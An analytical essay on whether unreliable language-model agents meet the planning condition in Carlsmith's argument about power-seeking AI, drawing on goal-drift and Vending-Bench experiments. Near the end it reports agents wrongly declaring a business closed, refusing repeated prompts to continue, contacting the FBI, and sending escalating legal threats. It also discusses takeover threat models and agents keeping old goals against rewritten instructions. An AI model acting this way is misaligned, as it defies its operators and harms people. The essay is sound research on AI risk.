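# Do unreliable AI agents meet the planning condition in arguments about power-seeking AI?

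## The power-seeking argument and the place of planning in it

The power-seeking argument is about how artificial intelligence could permanently take control of the future from humanity. Its premises are that people will build AI systems that pursue objectives, that some of those objectives will differ from what the designers intended, and that a capable system with such an objective will tend to gather power, since power helps with almost any aim. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom put forward the core idea around 2010. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, developed it into one of the leading explicit versions while at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The risk in the title is existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith, following the philosopher Toby Ord, takes to mean the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

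### The six premises

Carlsmith breaks the argument into six premises and gives each a rough probability. The short names below come from *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, in which Thorstad (2026) rejects the usual support for two of the premises, Alignment Difficulty and Power-Seeking.

1. Possibility: by 2070 it will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, that plan, and that understand what power would bring about.
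2. Incentives: there will be strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. Alignment Difficulty: designers will find it much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways, in any situation they meet once deployed, than to build ones that would do so and yet look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Power-Seeking: some deployed systems will meet situations in which faults in their objectives lead them to seek power in unintended ways, with very large effects. Carlsmith's suggested mark is more than a trillion dollars of damage in total.
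5. Disempowerment: some of this power-seeking will add up to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity.
6. Catastrophe: that disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith's main arguments don't depend on the year 2070. He chose it so that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see the claims confirmed or refuted.

The order of the premises matters much more, because Carlsmith considers each one on the assumption that all the earlier ones hold. Incentives is therefore a claim about what companies and governments would want if the systems were already feasible, and someone who doubts that they ever will be can still accept it. Thorstad states the six premises without making any of them conditional on the earlier ones.

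Because the argument is conditional in form, "such systems" must mean the same thing in every later premise as it does in Possibility. This matters for unreliable agents because a loose notion of planning makes Possibility easy to grant, but turns Alignment Difficulty and Power-Seeking into claims about a broad class of systems, including some that plan poorly, and those claims need more support. A strict notion instead makes Possibility harder to support. Carlsmith warns that one can slide between weaker and stronger concepts at different points in the reasoning.

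### Three properties of the systems in question

The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which must have advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness.

A system has advanced capabilities if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that, when done at a high level, confer real power in today's world. Carlsmith's examples include scientific research, engineering, hacking, political and military strategy, and persuasion. This bar is lower than matching humans at everything, let alone superintelligence. Carlsmith set it low on purpose, because he would rather include some systems that pose little threat alone than leave out ones that matter. Many smaller systems working together can also count as one system if they come close to automating the tasks completely.

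Agentic planning means, roughly, making and carrying out plans to reach objectives, using a model of how the world works. Carlsmith's standard example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. The planning condition requires the systems in the argument to do agentic planning. A capable system does not necessarily do so. Carlsmith notes that translating languages and classifying proteins do not seem to require it, at least at the levels of performance he knew of.

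To have strategic awareness, a system must plan with a model of the world that is broad and accurate enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the physical world. Carlsmith's informal test is whether the system could answer questions such as "what would happen if I had access to more computing power" about as well as a human could, and whether it uses the same knowledge when it plans. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, plans very well but fails this test because its model covers only the game. A language model could fail even if it knows a great deal about governments, money and computers, because that knowledge may not guide what it does.

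Strategic awareness is by definition a property of the models an agent uses to plan, so it depends on planning. If an agent's planning is patchy, its strategic awareness is also in some doubt.

### Why the argument depends on planning

An instrumental reason is a reason to want one thing for the sake of another. For example, someone who wants to see a play has an instrumental reason to buy a ticket. Carlsmith uses "power" to mean whatever helps a wide variety of agents with a wide variety of objectives in a given environment, so almost any agent has some instrumental reason to want it. He suggests thinking of power as a stock of options, because an agent with more options is more likely to have one that leads to an outcome it prefers. Bostrom lists several things that are useful in this way, including staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, getting smarter, and acquiring better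 technology and more resources. This general idea is called instrumental convergence. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, illustrates it with a line adapted from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that a dead agent cannot fetch the coffee, so even an agent with a very modest goal has some reason to avoid being switched off.

The argument that a system will seek power because power would help it has four premises. The system has an objective, some resource would make success more likely, the system's model of the world represents that fact, and the system chooses what to do by comparing where its possible actions lead. When all four hold, the system will favour actions that secure the resource, other things equal. Without the last premise, the resource's usefulness cannot influence what the system does. A larger fuel supply would help a thermostat keep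 a house warm through the winter, but the thermostat does not try to obtain one because it does not compare outcomes. This is why the argument includes planning. Carlsmith says he chose his definition to pick out the kind of goal-directed thinking that makes the instrumental value of power relevant to how a system behaves.

He also separates power-seeking from ordinary harm. Suppose an AI system runs an electrical grid that serves two towns, and a fault in its objectives makes it send electricity to only one of them during certain storms. People could suffer badly, but the future of humanity would not be at stake. The system would be seeking power, however, if it broke into other computers to improve its calculations or resisted when engineers tried to take it off the grid.

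Carlsmith mainly compares power-seeking AI to nuclear contamination, which spreads, is hard to clean up, and can do enormous damage, but isn't trying to spread or to avoid the clean-up. A power-seeking agent would be trying, perhaps with more intelligence than the people working against it. Pathogens and computer viruses fall somewhere in between, since selection or design has shaped them to copy themselves, but they lack the agency and intelligence that worry Carlsmith. The later premises rely heavily on this contrast. A system that does not seek power can do harm only with the power it already has, and it will not fight to keep that power when humans step in. Carlsmith finds it much harder to see how people would fail to notice and contain such a problem before it became existential.

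Carlsmith also distinguishes bad objectives from poor performance. He imagines an AI system whose designers want it to make money on the stock market. It tries to, but misjudges a share price and loses money. The designers did not intend the loss, but the system had the right objective, so Carlsmith counts this as a failure of competence. He reserves "misaligned" for unintended behaviour that comes from problems with the objectives themselves, and adds that such behaviour is typically competent. His worry is closer to an employee who steals from the company than to one who gives a bad presentation.

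This reasoning requires planning, but several writers doubt that planning is enough. Thorstad points out that an agent will not necessarily pursue power just because power would help it reach its goals. Money would help him with many of his own goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The full argument also requires agents that would pursue power to the point of disempowering everyone. In a February 2025 essay, Carlsmith concedes that his earlier work left instrumental convergence too vague. He says that predicting power-seeking requires weighing an AI's options and motives as a whole, including the chance that an attempt to gain power would fail. Both points concern what a planning agent would choose, and neither gives a reason to expect power-seeking from a system that does not plan.

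Tarsney is more sympathetic and tries to make the idea precise. He models an agent's situation as a decision tree, a diagram whose branching points are either the agent's choices or matters of chance. The agent gives each final outcome a value and follows the strategy with the highest expected value, which is the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Tarsney concludes that power is, to a degree, a convergent goal for such agents. He also finds that nobody can rank every set of options by power without knowing something about the agent's final goals, which limits how predictive the result is. He finds it most predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

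Tarsney assumes that the agent in his model will choose what is best by its own lights at every later choice, so it always follows its strategy, although chance can spoil the results. Carlsmith's definition requires much less, and he says explicitly that a planner need not maximise expected value. The cleanest formal support for instrumental convergence therefore concerns an agent that follows its strategy far more consistently than Carlsmith's definition requires, and far more consistently than the agents people actually use.

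### Agents built from language models

Most of those agents are built around a language model, a system that learns from very large amounts of text to produce more text. Tarsney remarks that such a model is not particularly agentic on its own. Developers make it more agentic by running it in a loop. A user states an objective in ordinary language, and the model writes a plan. Surrounding software carries out each step with tools such as a web browser or a program that executes code, then feeds the result back to the model, which chooses the next step. The software usually also keeps standing instructions and some record of earlier steps. The model, loop and tools together make up a language-model agent.

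A run is one complete attempt by an agent at one task. Two runs of the same task can go quite differently, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and because websites and files change. The success rate is the share of runs that end with the task done. It doesn't show why runs fail, so two agents with the same rate may differ in whether they make bad plans or carry out good plans badly.

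A hypothetical case illustrates the second kind of failure. A user asks an agent to get her from New York to San Francisco for a meeting at two o'clock on Tuesday, for under $900. The agent looks up the address, allows for the time difference and compares fares. It decides to book the flight first, because seats are running out, and then a hotel within walking distance of the meeting. A good human assistant would do much the same. The agent books the flight, but the hotel's website returns an error. After several retries, the agent starts a new search with the wrong week entered. It books a room for the following Tuesday, tells the user that everything is ready, and stops.

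By Carlsmith's distinction, this is a failure of competence, like the stock trader's loss. The objective was fine and nobody lost any power. But an agent with a bad objective could have the same weakness. It might see that extra computing power would serve its ends, make a sensible plan to get some, and then fill in the wrong week. It would still have been trying to gain power while the plan lasted, and in Carlsmith's comparison, trying is what separates such an agent from nuclear contamination.

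Some restatements of the argument explicitly require persistence. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) lists among its preconditions that some AI systems pursue goals "consistently over long time periods", which the travel agent would struggle to satisfy. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, starts from the claim that humans will likely build advanced AI systems with long-term goals. This is a different requirement, since an agent could have a goal that reaches decades ahead and be very bad at pursuing it. Carlsmith's short definition mentions neither consistency nor length of time, though he warns that sufficiently weak or loose forms of planning may not support the predictions about power that the argument relies on.

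Does an agent that plans a trip well but then books the wrong week meet the planning condition? If it meets the condition only partly, what follows for the premises about incentives, alignment, power-seeking, disempowerment and catastrophe, which all assume that the systems plan?

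## What the definition of agentic planning requires

Carlsmith says a system engages in agentic planning if it "makes and executes plans, in pursuit of ...", and does so "on the basis of models of the world". He thinks this comes close to plain agency. He prefers to talk about planning because people are tempted to say that a microwave is trying to warm their food, but much less tempted to say that it is planning to. The definition doesn't specify a success rate, task length or level of skill. It might still imply some such requirement, since a system must carry out plans as well as make them.

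### The four clauses

Carlsmith explains planning with examples of ordinary human thinking. Besides the trip to San Francisco, he mentions working out the safest way to cut down a tree and then cutting it down, and designing a component of a particle collider. As he describes it, the planner has a model of the world that represents which actions cause which outcomes, and uses it to choose actions whose outcomes rate highly by some set of criteria. Some computer programs do exactly this, either by searching through possible sequences of actions and scoring each one, or by working backwards from the desired result.

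The criteria are the planner's objectives, which can be complicated. Talking about objectives helps people separate what someone wants from what they believe and what they can do. If a man walks to a shop that closed an hour ago, his neighbours conclude that he wanted milk and was wrong about the opening hours, not that he wanted to visit a closed shop.

His mistake also shows how little the clause about models requires. He acted on a wrong model of the neighbourhood. Carlsmith sets a standard of accuracy for strategic awareness but not for agentic planning, which can also rely on a model of just a single board game.

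The requirement to execute plans excludes systems that only write them. Carlsmith imagines prompting a language model like GPT-3 to continue a text that introduces an excellent business plan. The model might write a very good plan, but it would not do so in order to choose actions that promote its objectives, so it would not qualify.

*AI Wellbeing* (2025), a philosophical paper on whether existing AI systems can have wellbeing, similarly distinguishes a language model alone, which cannot execute long-term plans, from the agents that developers build around one. Its main example is a group of agents in a simulated world called Smallville. Each agent's plan determines how it acts during the day, and the agent can revise the plan in response to events, which is different from failing to execute it.

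An agent can plan even if no single part of it does. Carlsmith describes a company that uses several programs to automate its chief executive's strategic work. One proposes plans, another predicts how much they would earn, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth splits the chosen plan into tasks for other systems. None of these programs needs to have higher earnings as its objective, but together they plan in pursuit of that objective. By the same reasoning, a language-model agent can meet the definition even if the language model inside it would not meet it alone.

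### "Close enough", "at least sometimes"

People dispute whether humans really choose actions in this two-part way. Carlsmith avoids the dispute by requiring only that humans do something "close enough" to choosing this way to justify predicting their behaviour on that basis, "at least sometimes". He applies the same standard to AI systems, which puts no specific limits on their internal algorithms as long as treating the system as a planner gives the right predictions.

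Similarity to human planning is a matter of degree. Pulling a hand away from a hot stove is more like a reflex than a plan, and Carlsmith accepts that much of what people do may be closer to that than to planning a trip. But he doesn't think that finding simple rules underneath a behaviour settles whether it is planning, because all complex thinking consists of many simple steps. A system can be closer to or further from trip-planning in several respects. He mentions the sophistication and flexibility of its models and plans, but not how often the plans work.

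He then lists ten things he does not assume. Most important for unreliable agents, he does not assume that a planner plans in all circumstances. He also does not assume that its objectives are simple, long-term, or constant across circumstances. An agent whose objective changes from finding a cheap flight today to tidying a spreadsheet tomorrow can qualify, as can one whose only objective concerns the next five minutes.

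Planning can also be episodic, meaning limited to a particular task, rather than "ongoing" and "open-ended". An agent may have no objectives until somebody gives it a task, and it may plan a single action instead of a series. This fits language-model agents well, since they typically start when a user gives an instruction and stop when the task appears finished.

The definition also does not require a planner to maximise expected value, as the agent in Tarsney's model does. A planner does not need to contain an explicit formula for its objective or learn while in use. A system can qualify even if it only answers questions or only plans how to divide its own computing effort, and even though outsiders may find it hard to tell whether it is planning.

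His examples of planners are fairly narrow. MuZero qualifies because it learns a model of a game, such as chess or an Atari video game, and uses it to plan its moves. The game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero also qualify, as do various self-driving cars, as far as he understands them. Thermostats, forest fires, balls rolling downhill and robots that twitch at random do not, because none of them does anything close enough to planning with a model of the world. He is undecided about AlphaStar, which carries out complex and flexible strategies over long games of StarCraft, because he can't tell how far it represents the long-term consequences of its actions and acts on those representations.

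These examples suggest that the definition is not a test of reliability. A working thermostat almost always keeps a room at the right temperature. Carlsmith notes that the researcher Katja Grace often uses forest fires as a counterexample to definitions of agency, because a fire tends to bring about one type of outcome fairly robustly without being an agent. If dependable results made something a planner, both would qualify, but Carlsmith excludes them because of how their results come about.

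People disagree about what must happen inside a system for it to count as planning. Open Philanthropy asked for outside reviews of Carlsmith's draft, and he collected many of them in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). In the discussion that followed, the reviewer Ben Garfinkel compared two versions of AlphaGo. One runs a tree search, which simulates many possible continuations before it chooses a move, while the other has no search and returns whatever move its training favours. Garfinkel thought only the first version plans in a strict sense, because it can improve its decision by searching for longer, without more training.

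Carlsmith replied with a looser notion. On his account, a system plans when something like simulation takes place in it and its output depends on that simulation, at least partly and in the right way. He granted that a network without search could do this in principle, though it would be hard for one with few layers. Carlsmith and Garfinkel disagree about the process that leads to a move. Even Garfinkel's stricter notion requires only that more thought improve the decision, which is possible for a player who still loses most games.

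### Does executing a plan mean succeeding?

In ordinary English, executing a plan can mean working through its steps or completing them, and neither is the same as reaching the goal. A general can execute a plan perfectly and still lose the battle because the plan was bad.

An agent can plan badly and still be planning by Carlsmith's definition. Suppose a weak chess player sees a way to win her opponent's queen in three moves. She plays the first two but overlooks a reply that lets her opponent win the game. She had an objective, a model of the game and a plan, and she chose her moves because of the plan. A friend who knew that she was after the queen could have predicted those moves.

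A player can plan and still lose. If two copies of AlphaZero play each other and one loses, the loser was planning just as much as the winner. A player's success rate also depends on its opponent, so any minimum success rate would have to be set for a particular task and level of difficulty, and the definition specifies neither.

A traveller who misses a connection is a slightly different case, because she doesn't complete the steps of her plan. Suppose snow delays her flight from New York to Denver, and she misses her connection to San Francisco. If executing a plan meant completing it, she would no longer count as an agentic planner, although her thinking hadn't changed. Carlsmith probably didn't mean this, since he uses air travel as a model case and people often miss connections. Her response to the delay also looks like planning. She finds the next flight, asks the airline to move her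 onto it and warns the people she is meeting. Anyone who knew where she was going and why could have predicted most of this.

The phrase "makes and executes plans" describes what a system does in general. It can be true of a system that fails to carry out some of its plans, just as a baker who burns a batch still makes and sells bread. But a planner still has to carry out some of its plans, and the wording doesn't determine how many.

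In his two-part description, Carlsmith says that planners select actions that "lead to" outcomes they rate highly. Since planners use their models to make the selection, the more natural reading is that the actions lead to such outcomes according to the model. A literal reading would instead require success, implying that an action that led to a bad outcome was not the result of planning.

Carlsmith's footnote on alignment supports this. He imagines that Bob, who wants as many paperclips as possible, builds Fred, who wants the same thing. Fred counts as fully aligned with Bob as long as he keeps trying to maximise paperclips, even in situations where his efforts reduce the number of paperclips or kill Bob. Fred's execution reliability, the probability that he succeeds when he tries to carry out a plan, could be zero in those situations, but Carlsmith still attributes the same objective to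 him.

### Failing at a plan and having none

A language-model agent might complete a task in one run out of ten for two very different reasons. It might make a reasonable plan every time and act on it, but fail in nine runs because something goes wrong, such as a mistyped date. Or it might make a good plan in one run and do nothing like planning in the other nine, perhaps repeating the same search until it runs out of time.

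The agent that always tries and usually fails is like the chess player, and it meets the definition. The agent that rarely plans is a harder case. Carlsmith allows for systems that don't plan in all circumstances, but ten runs of the same task take place in roughly the same circumstances, and whether the agent plans in a given run may be largely chance. He doesn't discuss that kind of variation. The agent clearly meets the definition during the run in which it plans, but it's less clear that this makes it the kind of system his argument is about.

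Another agent writes an excellent plan for a trip and then opens weather reports for cities that nobody mentioned. Like the language model that only writes a business plan, it is not executing its plan, because the plan has no effect on its actions. This would be true even if it eventually found the right flight by chance and booked it. But a system may follow a different plan from the one it writes down. If the agent ignored its stated plan and every step moved the user's money towards a particular account, it would probably be executing an undisclosed plan.

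Whether an agent failed at a plan or had none depends on whether a plan explains its actions, which can be tested by changing the situation. If the traveller's meeting moved to the following day, she would stop hurrying and might choose a cheaper flight. If the opponent's queen moved to safety, the chess player would probably call off her attack. The agent with the weather reports would keep reading them even if the meeting changed. Like the traveller and the chess player, the hypothetical agent that booked a hotel for the wrong week had a plan. It looked for a hotel near the meeting because the user had to get there, and presumably it would have looked elsewhere if the meeting had been elsewhere.

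Some agents' failures fall between bad luck and a complete absence of planning. An agent might follow its plan for an hour and then drift into something else. Such an agent lacks execution coherence, which means that its later behaviour does not stay close enough to the plan to carry it out.

### Two readings of the text

The sustained-pursuit reading of the planning condition requires an agent to pursue objectives reliably and coherently over long tasks, while the occasional-competence reading requires only that it sometimes plan competently.

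The best evidence for the sustained-pursuit reading comes from Carlsmith's later discussion of power-seeking. He writes there that the planning and strategic awareness in the argument must be "robust enough to license predictions" of this form: if a system would be planning in pursuit of a bad objective in some circumstance, gaining power there would promote the objective, and the system's models put it in a position to recognise this, then we should expect it to seek power there by default. Carlsmith adds that he tried to build something like the validity of such predictions into his definitions. A system whose planning is not robust enough to support them therefore falls outside what he was trying to define, even if it seems to fit the wording.

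His human examples also suggest that he has fairly robust planning in mind. Designing part of a particle collider involves many steps that depend on one another, and an engineer who kept losing track of the design would not finish it. He expects people to build planning systems mainly because planning is useful. He describes it as a powerful and general way of acting that results in a favoured set of outcomes, so planning that rarely produced those outcomes would not be much use.

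The claim that planning requires long tasks has much less support. Planning can be episodic and can concern a single action, so it need not be sustained for long. Carlsmith also describes "myopic agentic planners", which have only short-term objectives and which he thinks may be safer. A system can therefore be a planner without long-term objectives. The most defensible version of the sustained-pursuit reading requires robustness but not long tasks.

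The occasional-competence reading has more direct support in the definition, which includes the phrase "at least sometimes" and the statement that planners need not plan in all circumstances. When discussing ways to make APS systems safer, Carlsmith also suggests that a system with broad skills might do strategically aware planning only on a narrow set of inputs. He treats this as a way to limit an APS system, not as a reason to stop calling it an APS system.

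Carlsmith's division of the three properties is further evidence that agentic planning does not require reliability. He includes a standard of performance in advanced capabilities and a standard of accuracy in strategic awareness, but he adds no standard of reliability to agentic planning. An agent that bungled nearly everything it tried could still be a planner, though it would not be an APS system because it would lack advanced capabilities.

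However, these passages don't fully support the occasional-competence reading. Carlsmith declines to assume that a system plans in all circumstances, but this is compatible with requiring it to plan in most of them. He introduces the phrase "at least sometimes" in a remark about humans, who plan every day and usually carry out plans such as getting to the airport. The phrase allows for imperfect planners, but it doesn't establish that one good plan in a thousand attempts would be enough.

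### How much success prediction needs

The definition, then, sets no reliability threshold, but it does require that a system's behaviour be predictable from its objectives. An observer makes such predictions by working out which actions would serve the objectives and expecting the system to take them. This cannot work if the system's actions bear no relation to what would serve its objectives. If a system got nearly everything wrong, in no consistent direction, an observer would have no reason to attribute one objective to it over another. A planner therefore has to get some things right, even if only the early steps of plans that later fail. The power-seeking argument may require more than the definition does.

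The necessary success rate can be low. Suppose that booking a trip takes five correct choices, each from ten options. An agent that chose at random would succeed in one run out of 100,000, so an agent that succeeds in one run out of ten does so 10,000 times as often. An observer who assumes it is trying to book the trip will predict its behaviour much better than one who assumes it is acting at random. The failed runs may also fit the first assumption, for example if the agent finds the right flight every time and only goes wrong with the hotel.

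Random choice is an easy standard to beat, though. An agent that had memorised one booking routine would beat it without comparing any outcomes. The evidence for planning is stronger if the agent also makes sensible choices when the destination, the budget or the available flights change.

How often an agent must succeed also depends on what one wants to predict. An agent must usually book the right week for one to be confident that the user will have a room on Tuesday, but it can succeed much less often if one only wants to be confident that it will try to get her a room. Carlsmith's prediction about power is of the second, less demanding kind, because he uses "power-seeking" to mean active efforts to gain and maintain power. An agent that always tried to gain power and nearly always failed would still confirm his prediction.

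Carlsmith's prediction would hold much less well for an agent that plans in only one run out of ten. The prediction assumes that the system would be planning in the circumstance in question, which is uncertain for this agent. If it does nothing like planning in the other nine runs, an observer should not expect it to try to gain power in any particular run. Under the definition, then, how often a system plans matters more than how often its plans succeed.

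## Sticking to a plan as a separate requirement

Carlsmith's 2021 definition has no separate term for an agent's failure to stick to its plan, because the phrase "makes and executes plans" covers both choosing a plan and carrying it out. In two later essays, he separated the two and made persistence its own condition.

### Four conditions on agency

Carlsmith lists the conditions in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) and again, with small changes, in his February 2025 essay. Both essays ask what must be true of an AI system before it would seek power in the way the argument fears. Four of the conditions concern its agency:

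1. Planning capability: the system can search through possible plans, choose one by some criteria and execute it.
2. Planning-driven behaviour: in the case at hand, this kind of planning determines what the system does.
3. Adequate execution coherence: the system's later behaviour fits the chosen plan well enough that it carries the plan out, instead of abandoning or undermining it for other priorities.
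4. Inclusive search: the plans that the system considers include some for gaining power in unintended ways.

Carlsmith's example of poor execution coherence is a person who resolves to go to the gym every day and then doesn't. Such a person can plan, and may have thought hard about the resolution. Carlsmith points out that human agency often falls short in this way too, so such a lapse doesn't distinguish an AI system from people.

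An agent's search for plans can leave out a power-seeking one for two different reasons. Someone going to fetch coffee won't think of taking over the world to make sure they get it, and would reject the idea if it came up. A sociopath with no sense of guilt may never think of robbing his elderly neighbour, but would do it if the idea occurred to him.

Carlsmith adds two conditions on motivation. The system must care about causing some outcome in the world, and its concern must reach far enough ahead for it to gain power and then use it. (A third group of conditions concerns incentives.)

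In a footnote to the 2025 essay, Carlsmith says that existing AI agents already have planning capability, planning-driven behaviour, execution coherence and concern for outcomes, "at least in weak forms", but he doesn't say how weak. He finds it harder to judge whether they search widely enough or care about a long enough stretch of time. He expects stronger forms mostly because people want assistants that can plan a birthday party, finish a week-long coding project or run a company. That demand is a good reason to expect execution coherence to grow, but it doesn't show how much agents have now.

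The later essays are also relevant to the choice between the two readings of the planning condition. The sustained-pursuit reading makes persistence part of planning, whereas in these essays it is a further condition that a planner can fail to meet. This shows that Carlsmith came to find it natural to say that a system plans but doesn't stick to its plans, though it doesn't settle what he meant in 2021.

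### How much coherence is adequate

Carlsmith defines execution coherence relative to the plan the system has chosen, so how much an agent needs depends on the plan. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each day of dropping whatever plan it is following, independent of other days. It would almost never drop a ten-minute plan, but its chance of still following a five-year plan at the end would be about one in 90 million.

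How hard a plan is to stick to depends on how it is set up as well as how long it takes. Someone who resolves to save money every month has to resist spending it every month, but if she sets up an automatic transfer, she needs almost no willpower. An agent could similarly write its plan into a file that the surrounding software shows it at every step, or hand the remaining work to other programs. Copying itself to an outside computer might take an agent only minutes, while building up influence over a government would probably need years of consistent behaviour, from the agent or from whatever it had recruited.

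Whether an agent sticks to a plan is separate from how far ahead its goals extend, which Carlsmith treats as a condition on motivation. A system that cares only about finishing a coding task in the next ten minutes may not have time to break into other computers for extra processing power, even if that would be very useful. A system asked to help a company grow over five years has much more time.

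### Abandoning a plan and failing at it

Three people resolved to go to the gym every day, but a month later none of them had exercised. Anna decided each evening that she would rather watch television, Ben set out every evening but took the wrong bus, and Clara forgot. The 2024 essay describes a failure of execution coherence as giving up a plan for another priority, which only Anna did. Ben had excellent execution coherence but no execution reliability, because he kept trying to follow the plan and never reached the gym.

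Clara is harder to classify. She had no competing priority, but she didn't stick closely to her plan, so it seems reasonable to say she lacked execution coherence. Her case is relevant to language-model agents because they can access only a limited record of their earlier steps at once.

The philosopher Michael Bratman argues in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that an intention differs from a desire because it settles a question. Someone who intends to fly to San Francisco on Tuesday stops weighing up whether to go and starts working out how to get to the airport. Her plan is partial, so she can leave details such as the hotel until she needs them. It also rules out incompatible options, such as lunch in New York that day. People need plans like this because they have limited time to think and must coordinate with other people and with their own later selves, though giving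 up a plan can also be sensible.

Plans, as Bratman describes them, are stable but revisable. A traveller who reconsidered her trip every hour would lose most of the benefit of having decided, but she should still reconsider it if her client calls off the meeting. A change of plan is therefore not always a failure of execution coherence, though it looks like one when the agent has learned nothing that gives it a reason to change.

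Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, separated planning from sticking to a plan in a 2020 list of six dimensions of agency: self-awareness, planning, consequentialism, scale, coherence and flexibility. He treats each as a matter of degree. Planning means considering a wide range of possible sequences of behaviour. Coherence means the whole system works towards the plan it judges best, so a system could score high on planning and low on coherence. Flexibility means adapting plans as circumstances change instead of repeating old behaviour. Ngo doesn't require perfect scores, and he thinks an agent must keep a goal for more than a few minutes but not forever.

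Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might pretend to be aligned during training, contrasts "clean" with "messy" goal-directedness. A clean system has something like a distinct representation of its goal and a general ability to work out how to achieve whatever goal it represents. In a messy system, goal-directed behaviour comes from a mix of drives, habits and rules of thumb, with no sharp line between the goal and the skills that serve it. Messy systems can still make and follow plans, as people do, but how well they stick to a plan is more likely to vary with the situation, because a new situation can trigger a different habit.

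When interpreting evidence about AI agents, it helps to distinguish an agent that has stopped trying to reach its original objective, like Anna, from one that is still trying but acting on a mistake, like Ben. Only the first kind of failure is a lack of execution coherence.

### Experiments on goal drift

Goal drift is a change, during a run, in the objective an agent's actions serve. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it with a simulated investment fund. They gave each of four language models standing instructions either to maximise the fund's profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it owned, and they designed the market so that the two goals required different stocks. The main drift score compares a test run with an undisturbed run. If an agent puts 80% of its money into the right stocks in the undisturbed run and 60% in the test run,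 its score is 0.2.

In one test, agents received emails and news stories favouring the opposite of their assigned goal over 30 steps, each representing a quarter of a year. None of these messages contained a direct instruction to change goals. Agents simply told to maximise profits ended with drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93, and those simply told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Scores fell sharply when the instructions stressed that the assigned goal was the agent's only one.

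Another test required the agent to pursue profits until the fund met a certain condition, and then return to its main goal of cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after just 16 steps of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in 240 runs, although in the hardest conditions it failed to sell a few of its old holdings.

When the researchers asked the agents at the end what goal they were following, in a large majority of runs GPT-4o mini named one that conflicted with its instructions, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. This suggests that GPT-4o mini had lost its assigned goal, although a model that has just read a long record of its own profitable trades may be describing those trades. Without hostile messages, Claude 3.5 Haiku bought the right stocks after the switch but kept more of the wrong ones the longer it had spent pursuing profits, which is closer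 to failing to carry out a plan than to losing the goal.

Arike and colleagues also tested what caused the drift. When they replaced the profit-seeking phase with one meaningless message of the same length, most agents drifted much less. When they instead replaced the agents' earlier replies with random strings, drift grew with the number of strings. Agents seem to continue whatever pattern they find in their own record. The researchers call this evidence suggestive, since most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant. If they are right, the agents failed partly because they were too stable. They kept following one part of the plan after it should have ended, so they lacked what Ngo calls flexibility.

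Newer models do much better on the original test. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated it with more explicit instructions and a scoring method that let agents recover from a lapse. GPT-4o mini drifted again. GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B showed no drift over 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations.

The researchers then had these models take over from a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further, so they adopted the wrong goal along with the run's record. The versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash that reason at length before acting typically identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the right goal. Most models recovered much more easily in a different simulation,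 in which they ordered a queue of hospital patients.

In a longer test that combined the takeover with a change of goals, most models put new money into the right stocks but didn't sell the wrong ones they had inherited. Menon and colleagues count this as goal drift because the instructions told the agents to use their whole budget. The case is mixed, though, since the new purchases did serve the right goal. Unclear instructions can cause similar failures. In the simpler takeover test, GPT-5-mini followed its goal consistently only when the instructions said explicitly that the budget included stocks it already held.

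In another experiment, the researchers rewrote the standing instructions after 15 steps, replacing the profit goal with the emissions goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profits, so they persisted with their original goal even though they failed to follow the new instructions.

All these tests measure how firmly an agent holds a goal assigned in its instructions. Carlsmith's argument, however, concerns objectives that a system pursues against its designers' intentions, and Arike and colleagues did not study goals that models acquire during training. An agent might hold such a goal more or less firmly than an assigned one. Greater steadiness, though useful, could also increase risk. Menon and colleagues point out that agents often fail to hold a goal over long runs, which currently limits the risk from deceptive agents.

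### Running a business unattended

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, designed a longer and duller job. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), each agent ran a simulated vending machine. It started with $500, paid a fee of $2 a day, and had to find suppliers by email, order stock, set prices and get a helper program to fill the machine. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages.

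Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,217.93, compared with $844.05 for the one person who tried the task. But its lowest result was $476, and it sold nothing in at least one run.

Most failures began with the same small mistake. The agent read an expected delivery date in a supplier's email, assumed on the morning of that date that the goods had already arrived, and tried unsuccessfully to fill the machine. A person could have waited and tried again. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead decided that the business had collapsed and announced that the business was closing. When the daily fee continued, it tried to report the charge to the FBI as a crime. It refused the software's repeated prompts to carry on.

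That agent stopped selling snacks because it wrongly believed that the business no longer existed, not because it had found a more attractive goal. Stopping would have made sense if the belief had been true. Claude 3.5 Haiku made a similar mistake about a delivery. It stopped trying to run the shop but kept trying to recover its money, emailing the supplier every day with increasingly wild legal threats.

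Agents did not fail simply because their memory filled up. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after its memory filled up, while Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped 86 days before its memory filled up. Across the models, the correlation between the day memory filled up and the day sales stopped was only 0.167.

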